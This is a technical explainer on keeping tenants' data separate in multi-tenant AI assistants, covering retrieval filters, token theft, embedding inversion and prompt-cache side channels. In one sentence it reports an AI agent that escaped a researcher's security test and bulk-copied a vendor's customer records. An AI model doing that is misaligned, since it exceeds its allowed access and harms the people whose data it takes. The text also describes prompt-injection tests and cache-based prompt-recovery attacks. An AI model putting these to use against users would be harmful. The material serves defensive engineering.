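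The vendor could close the gap by rejecting any query that mentions a table outside the approved set and adding row-level rules to the tables. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Text-to-SQL solution powered by Amazon Bedrock* describes a similar design, which applies row-level security and validates the model's SQL before running it.

PAR Technology also describes its three layers of defense (the signed request, a check on the question and the filtered data) as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. But a language model checks the question. It rejects vague requests such as "everything you have on all the businesses", which probably makes the answers more accurate, but it can't serve as a boundary between tenants. PAR reports no exposure between tenants in more than 50,000 queries. That is encouraging for ordinary use but weak evidence of protection against a determined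 attacker, since most of those queries presumably came from restaurant managers who wanted their own figures, and the count can only include leaks that somebody noticed.

### Long conversations and jobs that run at night

A user's access rights can change after login. Suppose the claims manager moves to Alder's marketing department at noon and an administrator withdraws her access to contracts. If the software checked her rights only when the conversation began, she could keep asking about prices for the rest of the day. According to NHI Mgmt Group, the Model Context Protocol's guidance calls for a check on every request. The check should also look up her current rights, because a token issued at 11:45 may still list the old ones.

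Even then, the price ceiling may remain in the conversation, and she could ask for a summary of the morning's discussion without triggering a new search. The vendor can record which documents each answer drew on and recheck the user's access to them before reusing the text, or start a new conversation when a user's rights change. Approvals have the same timing problem. If the manager approves a payment at 11:50 and the tool runs at 12:10, the tool should check her rights at 12:10.

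Background jobs run with no user present. Alder might want a summary of new invoices every Monday at 6 a.m. The easy way to provide it is a program that works through the tenants in turn, using one service account that can access all their data. If a programming error keeps Alder's identity in memory when Birch's job starts, Birch receives Alder's summary.

It's safer to store the tenant and the user with the job as soon as the server has verified both. When the job runs, the software confirms the user still has the necessary rights, gets a short-lived credential for that tenant alone, and stops if the tenant is missing. If the user leaves Alder, the job should stop until Alder's administrator gives it a new owner. Some customers will find this annoying, but otherwise the job could run for years on the authority of someone who no longer works there.

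### Many customers' credentials in one place

A nightly job may also need to read Alder's email or sales records in another company's product. Most such products use OAuth, a standard that lets a customer give an application access without sharing a password. The application receives an access token, which often expires within hours, and a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens while nobody is logged in. A vendor that offers these connections to 200 tenants soon holds tokens that give access to all 200 companies' other systems.

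Salesloft, a sales software company, held such tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. According to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then reached Drift's cloud systems from there and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into either system or why the tokens were stored there.

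From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The intruder then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might give access to other systems. Google's investigators knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20.

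The theft required no flaw in Salesforce, which accepted genuine tokens. Short-lived access tokens would not have helped much, because the intruder had also taken the refresh tokens. Narrow permissions did limit the exposure of email. The intruder also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but Larsen and colleagues found that only accounts specifically connected to Drift were exposed, not the rest of each company's mail.

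Klue, which sells information about competitors, had a very similar breach in June 2026. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to insert code into the service that managed customers' connections, and the code collected customers' tokens. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity companies were among the victims. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) lists Slack, Google Drive and SharePoint among the products that customers had connected. Klue has since banned long-lived GitHub tokens of the kind the intruder used. The ban makes another break-in less likely, but it doesn't reduce what an intruder would find.

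A vendor can reduce it by requesting the narrowest permissions each feature needs and deleting the tokens of customers who have stopped using a connection. It can also encrypt each tenant's tokens under a separate key, which protects them if someone steals a copy of the database. Encryption would probably not have protected Klue's customers, because the intruder's code ran inside the service that had to use the tokens. To contain that kind of attack, the vendor needs to limit how much data a connection can export and be able to revoke every token within minutes. Klue was alerted to the suspicious activity by Salesforce, not by its own monitoring.

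### The vendor's own staff

Support engineers need to see some customer data, and the tools built for them often get less scrutiny than the product. WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, gave its sales and support teams a tool for looking up customers. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that the tool was reachable from the internet and accepted a weak credential intended for developers' own machines. An AI agent that had escaped from a researcher's security test found the tool on October 25 and copied records in bulk five days later. The tool did not limit the rate of requests, and WorkOS noticed the copying only after it had ended. The records included contact details and excerpts from support conversations.

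In November 2026, an attacker used a 1Password employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to the password manager company's systems, and copied customers' names and email addresses (1Password, 2026). The customers' stored passwords stayed safe because 1Password doesn't hold the keys that unlock them.

An assistant's vendor can't fully copy that design, because the model has to receive Birch's documents in readable form, but it can make staff access rare and visible. When Birch reports a fault, an engineer requests access to Birch's data for that support ticket, and a Birch administrator approves it. The system then issues a token that names the engineer, gives access only to Birch's records and expires after an hour. Birch can see in a log what the engineer opened. Many support tools let an engineer log in as a customer's user to reproduce a fault, but the engineer shouldn't do this,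 because the log would attribute the engineer's actions to that user.

These rules don't stop someone who can change the software. The intruders at Salesloft, Klue and 1Password all started with access to a GitHub account, and at Klue and 1Password they used it to run their own code inside the vendor's systems. A vendor that restricts its support engineers should also require a second person to approve every change to the code that handles customer data.

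## Can one tenant's search return another tenant's documents?

Suppose the server has correctly established that the claims manager works at Alder. Her question then goes to an index that also holds Birch's documents. The search ranks documents without regard to who owns them, so the vendor has to add the separation between tenants itself.

### Why relevance ignores ownership

An embedding model represents each chunk as a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings let a search match a question about hip replacements to a passage headed "joint surgery tariffs". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If every embedding has length 1, the similarity of a question and a chunk is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in their embeddings. Suppose the manager's question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8).

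| Chunk | Owner | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on the lowest hip replacement price to accept | Birch | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Contract clause on joint surgery | Alder | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Canteen menu | Alder | (1, 0) | 0.60 |

The first score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Birch's memo ranks first because it is closest in meaning, and the calculation doesn't use the owner column. A stricter cut-off wouldn't help, since it would remove Alder's own contract before Birch's memo. Arceo and Narsing point out that keyword search and combined methods have the same problem, because they also rank by relevance.

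Safe retrieval requires both that the document is relevant to the query, relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ, and that the user has permission to see it, P(*u*, *d*) = permit. A high relevance score can't make up for a refused permission.

Exact search compares a question with every chunk, which is slow when there are millions of chunks, so large systems usually use approximate search. A common method, HNSW, links each embedding to some of its near neighbors. The search starts at one embedding, follows links toward those closer to the question's embedding, and keeps a list of the best candidates found. It's fast but can miss a good match, and it becomes less reliable when most of the candidates belong to other tenants.

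### One index, many indexes or something in between

The vendor can separate the tenants' chunks in three main ways.

| Layout | How a search stays within one tenant | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An index for each tenant | The server opens only that tenant's index | The server opens the wrong index |
| A namespace (a named division of a shared database) for each tenant | The request names one division | The database doesn't check who owns the named division |
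| One index with a tenant filter | Every chunk carries a tenant label, and every search includes a condition on it | A search leaves out the condition, or a chunk has the wrong label |

Separate indexes are the easiest to reason about. But Qdrant, which makes a widely used vector database (a database for embeddings), says in its guide *Configure Multitenancy* that a separate collection for each tenant is "rarely the most efficient approach", because each collection uses its own resources. Qdrant's cloud service also limits a cluster to 1,000 collections by default, which a vendor that offers free trials might exceed. For most products, Qdrant recommends a shared collection with a tenant filter, and a dedicated shard (a section of the database) for each large tenant.

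The database will also run a search that has no tenant filter. Qdrant warns only that such searches are slower. A developer who forgets the filter gets plausible results and no error message. The vendor should therefore route all searches through one function that takes the tenant from the verified login and adds the filter.

Namespaces, which look safer than filters, still depend on the database to match each name to its owner. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes how ChromaDB, another vector database, failed to do this. Each collection belongs to a tenant and has a long unique identifier, but ChromaDB skipped the tenant check when a request included that identifier. One of the faulty queries checked whether the collection had been deleted but not which tenant owned it. As a result, any logged-in user who had the identifier of another tenant's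 collection could read, change or delete its contents.

These identifiers are hard to guess, which offers some protection, but they can appear in logs, error messages and web addresses. HiddenLayer tried to reach ChromaDB's makers four times between February and April 2026 and published a first flaw in May, having received no response. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45831* (2026), a public vulnerability record, describes a related fault in ChromaDB's permission system. The system checked whether a user held a permission but not which tenant it applied to, so a Birch user with permission to read collections could read Alder's. A vendor can reduce its exposure to both faults by keeping its own list, on the server, of which collection belongs to which tenant and never accepting a collection's identifier from the user or the model.

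Even a correct filter can leak a little information. Keyword search gives rare words more weight, so the database counts how many documents contain each word. By default, Qdrant makes this count across every tenant in the shard. As Alder loads documents that mention a rival hospital group, the rival's name becomes less rare, and matches for it in Birch's searches score slightly lower. An analyst at Birch who could see the scores might notice the change. The practical risk is probably small, but the leak breaks a promise that Birch can infer nothing about Alder. From version 1.19.0 onward, developers can restrict the count to one tenant, but they have to request this in each search.

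### Filtering during the search and after it

A tenant filter can run after the search has picked its best candidates, or during the search so that it considers only permitted chunks. Either approach can keep Birch's memo out of Alder's context, as long as the filter runs before the orchestrator assembles that context. The two approaches differ in how many of Alder's own documents the search finds.

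The manager needs five chunks, and the software fetches 25 because the filter will remove some. If there are 100 tenants with equally large collections, and all their documents are equally relevant to her question, the 25 chunks will include an average of 25 × 1/100 = 0.25 from Alder. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. In the other 78% of searches, the filter removes every chunk, and the assistant reports that it found nothing even though Alder's contract is in the index. Fetching 500 chunks would raise the average to five, but only a little over half of searches would have five or more left after filtering.

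Real documents aren't equally relevant. A question that names an Alder product will mostly retrieve Alder's files, so the example exaggerates the problem for such questions. It's more accurate for a vendor whose customers are all insurers with similar contracts. A developer who sees empty answers may also be tempted to loosen the filter, which would leak other tenants' documents.

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express the cost as an inflation factor:

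λ = (chunks in the index) / (chunks in the index that this user may read)

An HNSW search that filters by tenant afterwards needs a longer candidate list to keep finding the right chunks. With 100 tenants of equal size, the list must be 100 times longer, growing from 50 candidates to 5,000.

Filtering during the search avoids much of this work, but a search that follows links between neighboring chunks can get stuck before it reaches Alder's best one if it may not pass through Birch's. Han and colleagues describe two remedies from earlier research. Filtered-DiskANN adds links between chunks with the same label, and ACORN gives each chunk a longer list of neighbors so that enough permitted ones remain. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, can switch to exact search when few documents pass the filter, because approximate search may then be less accurate.

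The vendor should test how its own database behaves, because product descriptions can be misleading. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, which they call predicate pushdown, and they list pgvector, an extension to PostgreSQL, as one of them. But according to its documentation, pgvector applies filters after scanning the index when the index is approximate. With the default list of 40 candidates, a condition that matches 10% of rows leaves about four results, and a tenant with 1% of the rows would get 0.4 on average. Since version 0.8.0, developers can set pgvector to keep scanning until it has enough results or reaches a limit, by default about 20,000 rows.

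For a small tenant like Alder, a simpler method is to use an ordinary database index on the tenant column to find its few thousand chunks, then compare the question with each of them. The results are exact, and Han and colleagues found that a plain scan is faster than HNSW on small collections.

If an organization keeps a separate index for each role, a document that physicians, auditors and managers may all read must be copied into all three indexes. Tenants seldom share documents, so an index for each tenant creates little duplication. A vendor can reasonably use separate indexes for tenants and filters for roles within each tenant.

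### What Arceo and Narsing measured

Arceo and Narsing's experiment with three artificial tenants also gives the most direct measurements of what a permission check achieves. Each of the 300 documents was about 512 tokens (word fragments) long, roughly a page of text. Arceo and Narsing compared four configurations, running the exchange between model and tools either on the user's machine or on the server, each with and without a check on the user's attributes. They tested every configuration with the 300 attempts to get another tenant's material, 300 legitimate queries and 90 prompt injections. The injections included orders to ignore instructions, claims to be somebody else and requests for a debugging mode.

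| | No permission check | With permission check |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get another tenant's material that succeeded | 98–100% | 0% |
| Prompt injections that retrieved another tenant's material, user's machine | 72 of 90 (80%) | 0 of 90 |
| Prompt injections that retrieved another tenant's material, server | 56 of 90 (62%) | 0 of 90 |

The injections were less effective than plain requests. Arceo and Narsing explain that unchecked searches returned the forbidden documents through ordinary relevance ranking, so the hostile wording was unnecessary and may have made the queries less precise. The check stopped the injections because it ran in the search, where no wording could change the user's tenant, so the model never received forbidden text that an injection could make it reveal.

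The check worked as well on the user's machine as on the server, but only because nobody in the test tampered with the client. Moving the exchange to the server added about three seconds per answer and roughly halved the throughput under heavy load. The permission check itself added about 19 milliseconds, about 14 to contact the login service and 5 to find the right store. Users wouldn't notice this delay because the model took three to seven seconds to answer.

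The cost in missing results was much larger. Recall@5 is the share of the five best permitted results that a search actually finds. With filtering after the search and 25 chunks fetched for every five needed, it fell as the collection grew:

| Chunks in the index | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Each figure is exactly 100 divided by the number of chunks. Real collections wouldn't follow this rule so exactly, and it presumably comes from how Arceo and Narsing built the artificial data. The direction of the change is still credible because it matches the arithmetic of the 100 tenants. They measured this on sqlite-vec, a small database that can't filter during the search, and state that databases that can do so keep a recall of 1.000 at every size. Given pgvector's own documentation, a vendor shouldn't rely on that figure without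 measuring it.

Arceo and Narsing also report that the check raised precision, the share of returned chunks that are relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433. This is probably because the check shortened the lists. One relevant chunk among five gives 0.200, and removing other tenants' chunks raises the share without finding any more relevant ones. A separate index for each tenant, which returned full lists, also scored 0.200.

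### The four assumptions behind the zero

Beyond their measurements, Arceo and Narsing argue that the design guarantees zero leakage for any set of queries if four assumptions, labeled A1 to A4, hold. A clean result from 300 attempts also has statistical limits, but a false assumption is the more likely problem for a vendor.

Assumption A1 is that the login service connects each token to the right tenant. The experiment used a simple stand-in for a login service, so it couldn't reveal mistakes in a real one. This assumption failed at ServiceNow, where a flaw let an email address pass for proof of identity.

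Under A2, every document receives an ownership label when it enters the system, and nobody can change the label afterwards. In the experiment, the researchers knew who owned all 300 documents. In a real product, many programs create chunks. They might extract text from scanned letters, write summaries, or import old files overnight, and any of them could drop the label or attach the previous job's label. Labels could also be incomplete if a program saves space by storing identical files only once. Birch's invoice to Alder belongs to both tenants' collections, but the single stored copy may allow only one ownership label.

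*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, reports that defenses for search that combines embeddings with a graph of linked facts remained vulnerable when 5 to 10% of the labels were wrong. The vendor can have the database refuse any chunk without a tenant label. To catch wrong labels, it can regularly compare each chunk's label with the owner of the original file.

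A filter that uses a model to judge from the text whether a chunk is confidential may be useful as an additional warning, but it can't decide which tenant owns a document. *Protection Is Not One Event* finds a sharp divide between fixed permission checks and filters of this kind. In one company's system, the share of confidential cases the filter caught (its recall) fell to 74.35% when users didn't mention a project by name.

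Under assumption A3, the model may reveal anything it receives, so the system must enforce isolation before it builds the context. This is sensibly pessimistic, but the vendor might apply it only to search. A conversation summary, a saved memory or a tool's result can also carry Birch's text into Alder's context without passing through the index. The design also doesn't cover anything a shared model learned from tenants' data in training.

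A4 is that the database applies the filter it receives. Several products broke this assumption in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87017* (2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI, a platform for running AI assistants. Its search tool passed the database a list of the document collections that the user was allowed to read, but eleven of the supported databases ignored the list. Users could see the names and descriptions of other people's collections, although the documents themselves were stored elsewhere. Names alone can be damaging. If Alder had a collection called "Replacing Birch in 2027", for example, Birch could learn of the plan.

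Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. The software inserted users' text into the filter that controls which documents a search can return, without marking that text as plain data. A user could write text that changed the filter's meaning and retrieve documents it was meant to exclude. The advisory lists multi-tenant isolation as one of the affected uses.

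The databases' own row-level rules have had faults too. PostgreSQL keeps samples of the values in each table to plan its searches. According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713*, a user could write a special operator that exposed sampled values from rows the security rules were meant to hide. A user who can only ask for a price has no obvious way to do this, but an assistant that runs whatever SQL the model writes gives an attacker more opportunity to try. This is another reason to validate that SQL and install database updates promptly.

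Arceo and Narsing's software guards against a failure of A4 by checking the chunks again after every search, even when the database has already filtered them. If the database ignored the filter, the second check would remove Birch's chunks, and Alder would only get fewer results. A vendor should copy this and raise an alarm whenever the second check removes a chunk, because that means the database filter has failed. Neither check can detect a wrong label, since both rely on the same one.

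### Permissions and documents that change

A chunk's tenant rarely changes, but the list of people within the tenant who may read it can change every day. Many systems copy these permissions into the index when they load a document, so that searches can filter quickly. Suppose Alder's lawyers restrict a folder about a dispute with Birch at 9 a.m. and the index copies new permissions at midnight. For 15 hours, anyone at Alder who lost access can still find those files through the assistant, even though they can no longer open them in the file system.

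*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) measured a much shorter delay. In a simulated system that keeps embeddings and document details in separate stores, the two disagreed for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after each update. The test used 50,000 documents on one PostgreSQL server. Budigi and Sirigiri expect longer delays under heavy load, and a nightly copying job would make the delay far longer. Putting both in one database removes this gap because the database can update them together, but a delay remains if the original permissions are stored in Alder's own file system.

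Budigi and Sirigiri also simulated faulty filters in application code and found leaks in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), compared with none when the database did the filtering. That leak rate depends on the faults they chose to simulate. Their sample single-database query states the tenant condition in its text, where a developer could leave it out, even though they call the query correct by construction and say that nobody can forget the filter. Row-level security would support that claim better.

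Agents that do more than search can also make mistakes by acting on an old copy of a permission. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested teams of agents whose permissions changed while they worked. Agents that relied on a saved copy broke the current policy in 50% of 240 evaluations. That rate reflects the design of the test more than how often such errors occur in real products, because only half of the evaluations included an action that the current policy allowed. Refusing outdated requests prevented violations, but no work got done. Agents that reread the policy produced all 120 permitted actions, while those that started from an outdated plan produced none.

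For a document assistant, the vendor can filter by tenant during the search and then check the user's current permissions on the few files the search returns. If the best 20 chunks come from 12 files, the orchestrator checks permissions for those 12 in Alder's file system. This adds some delay, and the assistant must withhold the files if the file system doesn't respond, but the lawyers' restriction takes effect immediately.

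Deletion raises similar problems. When Alder deletes a contract, the vendor still has the document's chunks, their embeddings, their keyword index entries and perhaps several backups. Han and colleagues note that removing everything that belongs to one role from a large shared HNSW index can break the links between the remaining embeddings and force the vendor to rebuild the whole index. The vendor may therefore hide deleted chunks at once and remove them later, in which case its agreement with Alder should set a deadline for removal. If each tenant has its own index, the vendor can delete the entire index when a customer leaves.

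Marking a record as hidden or withdrawn is safe only if every program that reads the record obeys the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), which examines five memory systems for agents, argues that checking a record's origin can't show whether it has been withdrawn. Alder's withdrawn price list did come from Alder, so it passes every test of authenticity. Each time the software reads a record, it also needs to check whether the record is still valid.

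### Files that everyone at Birch can open

Search can also reveal documents that a tenant has shared too widely with its own staff. Someone in Birch's personnel department may have saved a salary list years ago in a folder that every employee can open. Few employees would have known where to find it, but a nurse who now asks the assistant what surgeons earn could receive the list in seconds.

In this case P(*u*, *d*) is "permit", and tenant isolation has held. Birch will probably blame the assistant anyway. The vendor can't decide who should see Birch's files, but before launch it can give Birch's administrators a list of sensitive-looking files that many people can open. It can also let them exclude folders and start with a small set of reviewed documents. If the assistant posts its answer in a group chat, every recipient needs permission, not just the nurse.

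The vendor should also be precise about what it promises. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found that many discussed leakage but few specified which form they were protecting against. If the vendor tells Birch only that the assistant "prevents data leakage", Birch may reasonably think this covers the salary list.

### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

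An attacker who steals an embedding can often reconstruct much of the original text using a technique called embedding inversion. Companies sometimes treat embeddings as anonymous because they look like meaningless rows of numbers.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested vec2text, a method for reconstructing a text from its embedding, on three embedding models. They trained one program on about 8.8 million short web passages to guess the text. The attack then embeds the guess, and a second program uses the difference between that embedding and the stolen one to improve the guess. This step repeats up to five times. The attacker needs the stolen embedding and the ability to send texts to the same embedding model, which anyone can do with a commercial service. Training both programs for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which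 a modestly funded attacker could afford.

The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related questions and instructions | General questions and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

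These texts were all 60 to 80 characters long, about one short sentence. A chunk of a contract may be 20 or more times as long, and an embedding of the same size has to represent all of it, so exact recovery should be much harder. The health-related texts also included common phrasings such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess, and none were clinical notes. Elaasar and Lopes found that even the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were generally close in meaning to the originals, so a thief could learn a good deal about short texts, such as users' questions. They didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, so their results don't show whether a thief could read Alder's exact price ceiling from an embedding.

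*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes an attack that needs less preparation, Zero2Text by Kim and colleagues. It requires no training and no earlier examples of the victim's texts paired with their embeddings. A general language model generates sentences, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen embedding. The attacker still needs query access to the victim's embedding model.

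Inversion adds little risk for a vendor that stores each chunk's text next to its embedding, because a thief who copies the database already has the text. It becomes important if the vendor keeps the text on its own servers and sends only the embeddings to an outside database company, or if it deletes Birch's documents but keeps their embeddings.

Some researchers have tried to protect embeddings and separate users' documents in one step, by changing the embeddings with a secret key for each access policy. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) analyzed several such designs in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*. One adds an extra block of numbers, called an anchor, to every embedding. If each tenant has its own policy, the anchors of different tenants are at right angles, so they add nothing to the score when items from different tenants are compared. If the anchor has length *M*, two items from the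 same tenant score at least *M*² − 1 before scaling, because their anchors add *M*² and their texts can subtract at most 1. Items from different tenants score at most 1. When *M*² is greater than 2, all of Alder's chunks therefore rank above all of Birch's for any question from Alder.

Another tenant's chunks can still be returned even if they rank lower, however. If Alder has three chunks and the search is set to return five, the last two will be Birch's unless a cut-off or filter removes them. Nouyep and colleagues found that the designs they tested isolated searches well but didn't keep the embeddings secret. A user who colluded with the database company and obtained a few hundred pairs of original and altered embeddings could work out how to reverse the alteration. Inversion could then turn the recovered embeddings into text. The altered embeddings could also reveal which policy a document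 belonged to.

Encryption that still allows embeddings to be searched reveals which records a search returns together. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) shows that an observer can learn sensitive information from this pattern without decrypting any of the records. A vendor that uses an outside database company should assume that the company could learn something about customers' documents, and should choose it as carefully as a company that stores the documents themselves. The vendor should also give embeddings the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates as the text they came from.

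## What else do tenants share besides documents?

Even when a search returns only Alder's chunks, copies of Alder's text can end up in places that Birch's sessions reach. While answering a question, the software may save the model's intermediate calculations, the finished answer, a note about the user's preferences and a full record for debugging. If the vendor trains a model on customers' files, some of that text can end up in the model too. Developers add most of these stores for speed or convenience, so they may forget to add the tenant labels and filters that protect the document index.

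### Why familiar text gets a faster answer

Before a model writes the first word of an answer, it calculates a set of numbers, called the key-value (KV) state, for each token in the context. A token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the server can calculate the numbers for those tokens once and use them for both. A prompt cache stores these numbers for reuse. It suits assistants because every request begins with the same standing instructions and tool descriptions.

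The match has to be exact from the first token. "Summarize the Birch contract for me" and "Summarize the Birch contract for Tuesday" match up to the last word, but "Please summarize the Birch contract" has no matching prefix with either because it starts with a different word.

A prompt cache lets the server skip part of the calculation and start answering sooner when a request begins with the same text as a recent one. Suppose Birch sends Alder a 40-page price proposal on Monday, and Birch's analyst wants to know whether Alder has started work on it. He uploads the same proposal to his own session and times the answer. If both tenants share a cache and the assistant places the file straight after its standing instructions, a fast start suggests that somebody at Alder has recently asked about the proposal. The analyst sees none of Alder's text, but the information is useful in a negotiation.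 He gets only one clean measurement, because his own upload puts the proposal in the cache.

### How much researchers have recovered

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial model services in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers compared 250 response times from such pairs with 250 from entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

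Gu and colleagues found caching at eight services. At seven of them, one customer's prompt sped up the answer to an unrelated customer. OpenAI was among the seven because one of its embedding models shared a cache across customers, but its chat model shared cached text only within a customer's organization. Testing a chat model cost less than $9. At least five services made changes after the researchers reported the results.

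A service may have a cache even if this kind of test doesn't detect one. DeepSeek's responses reported cache hits, but the researchers found no difference in its response times.

Reading someone else's prompt word by word is much harder than confirming a guess about a long text, and Gu and colleagues didn't manage it. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and a single wrong guess ruins every guess after it.

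Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, recovered prompts from the order of the answers rather than their timing. They attacked SGLang, a program for running models, on their own server. When requests are waiting, SGLang first serves those with the longest match in the cache, even if the match is longer by only one token. An attacker who submits several guesses for the next token of someone else's prompt can therefore tell which is right from the order of the answers. A second language model, on the attacker's machine, suggests the guesses.

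| Type of prompt | Fully recovered with no prior knowledge | Average guesses | Fully recovered when the attacker knew the template | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms with blanks to fill in | 56 of 180 | 4,843 | 170 of 180 | 3,115 |
| Role descriptions followed by a request | 120 of 153 | 1,502 | 151 of 153 | 1,234 |
| Single instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 2,183 | 997 of 1,000 | 948 |

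Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% without prior knowledge, but this counts prompts they recovered only in part. Their count of guesses also excludes the filler requests that made the order visible, so the attack sent more requests than the count shows. Still, when the attacker knew the template of a health questionnaire, just 60 requests revealed the user's gender, age, weight and height.

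The right-hand columns are closer to the fictional vendor's situation, because all its tenants use the same standing instructions and the analyst can probably get the model to reveal them. However, he can only type into a chat window or upload files, whereas the attackers in the experiment could write the whole prompt and limit each answer to one token. Their attack also recovered less text once more than 200 simulated users were active. The experiment ran on a single graphics processor, but in a large cloud service the analyst's guess might go to a machine that doesn't hold Alder's text.

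Timing attacks also work better under some conditions than others. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the delay was easier to see with long shared text, large models and slower processors, and that it nearly disappeared on a busy server. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on the commercial service where they checked, perhaps because services run larger models on more hardware. A vendor shouldn't rely on heavy traffic for protection, because an attacker can wait until traffic is light.

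### One provider account for all tenants

The large model providers now separate their customers' caches. OpenAI states that organizations never share them. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, caches are separate for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, on Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's own service, but only for each organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* describes a narrower boundary, the project. A vendor should test that narrower boundary before relying on it.

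None of this automatically separates Alder from Birch. The provider's customer is the vendor, so if the vendor sends every tenant's requests through one account, the provider treats them as coming from one organization that is entitled to reuse its own text.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in five open-source gateways, programs that pass many customers' requests on to model providers, using OpenAI and Anthropic as the providers. None of the gateways gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and when customers shared a credential, all five let one customer's request read another's cache entry. The researchers also tested OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, and found that one account could read another's cache entries for 12 of 28 models and routes, which carried about a third of the traffic they considered. On one live route, they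 recovered eight consecutive positions of a secret they had planted in a second account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) had already examined whether OpenRouter's shared credentials undid the providers' separation. *KeyPooling* reports that Fahey found cache reuse between accounts on OpenRouter's own credentials, but none when customers supplied their own.

An assistant that calls a provider with one credential has the same structure as these gateways. An attacker doesn't need to measure response times if the product reveals how many input tokens came from the cache. Providers return that number with every response because cached tokens are cheaper, and a vendor might pass it on in a usage report or an itemized bill.

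The vendor can check for the problem with four requests from two test tenants, using the method of Sun and colleagues. Tenant A sends a long random text, B sends the same text, A sends it again, and B sends a different one. If the caches are separate, the cached-token counts are 0, 0, *h*, 0, where *h* is the number of cached tokens in a match. The third count shows that the cache was working. A result of 0, *h*, *h*, 0 means B read A's entry. The random text has to exceed the provider's minimum length for caching, which is 1,024 tokens for recent OpenAI models and between 512 and 4,096 for Anthropic's.

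### What it costs to separate the caches

With OpenAI, the vendor can attach a different cache key to each tenant's requests, which "helps prevent cache-hit probing across customers", according to OpenAI's documentation. The server should derive the key from the verified login, as it does for any other tenant identifier. With Anthropic, the vendor could give each tenant a workspace, but Sun and colleagues report a limit of 100 workspaces per organization, too few for the fictional vendor's 200 tenants.

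Separate caches cost more because the provider has to process the standing instructions once for each tenant. For most recent OpenAI models, saving text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal processing price, and reusing it costs 0.1 times the normal price. The table applies these prices to 200 equally busy tenants whose questions arrive often enough to keep the cache from expiring. One unit is the normal price of processing the standing instructions once.

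| Questions from each tenant | No cache | One shared cache | A cache for each tenant | Extra cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 201 | 430 | 114% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2,001 | 2,230 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 20,001 | 20,230 | 1.1% |

Separate caches are expensive only for tenants who ask a few questions and then stop, and even then they cost much less than having no cache. These figures exclude the cost of the answers and the tenants' own text, so the effect on the total bill would be smaller.

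The vendor can avoid most of the extra cost by sharing only the standing instructions, which contain nothing from any tenant. To do this, the server inserts a tenant identifier directly after those instructions. A match must be exact from the first token, so Alder and Birch cannot share anything from the identifier onward. Sun and colleagues modeled a split at this point on 5,713 recorded requests and estimated that it would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5%.

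A vendor that runs its own models also needs more memory to keep a separate cache for each tenant. Wu and colleagues put the KV state at roughly one megabyte per token, so 3,000 tokens of standing instructions take about 3 gigabytes if the server stores them once, or 600 gigabytes if it keeps a copy for each of 200 tenants. Newer models need considerably less memory per token, but separate copies still take 200 times as much as a shared one.

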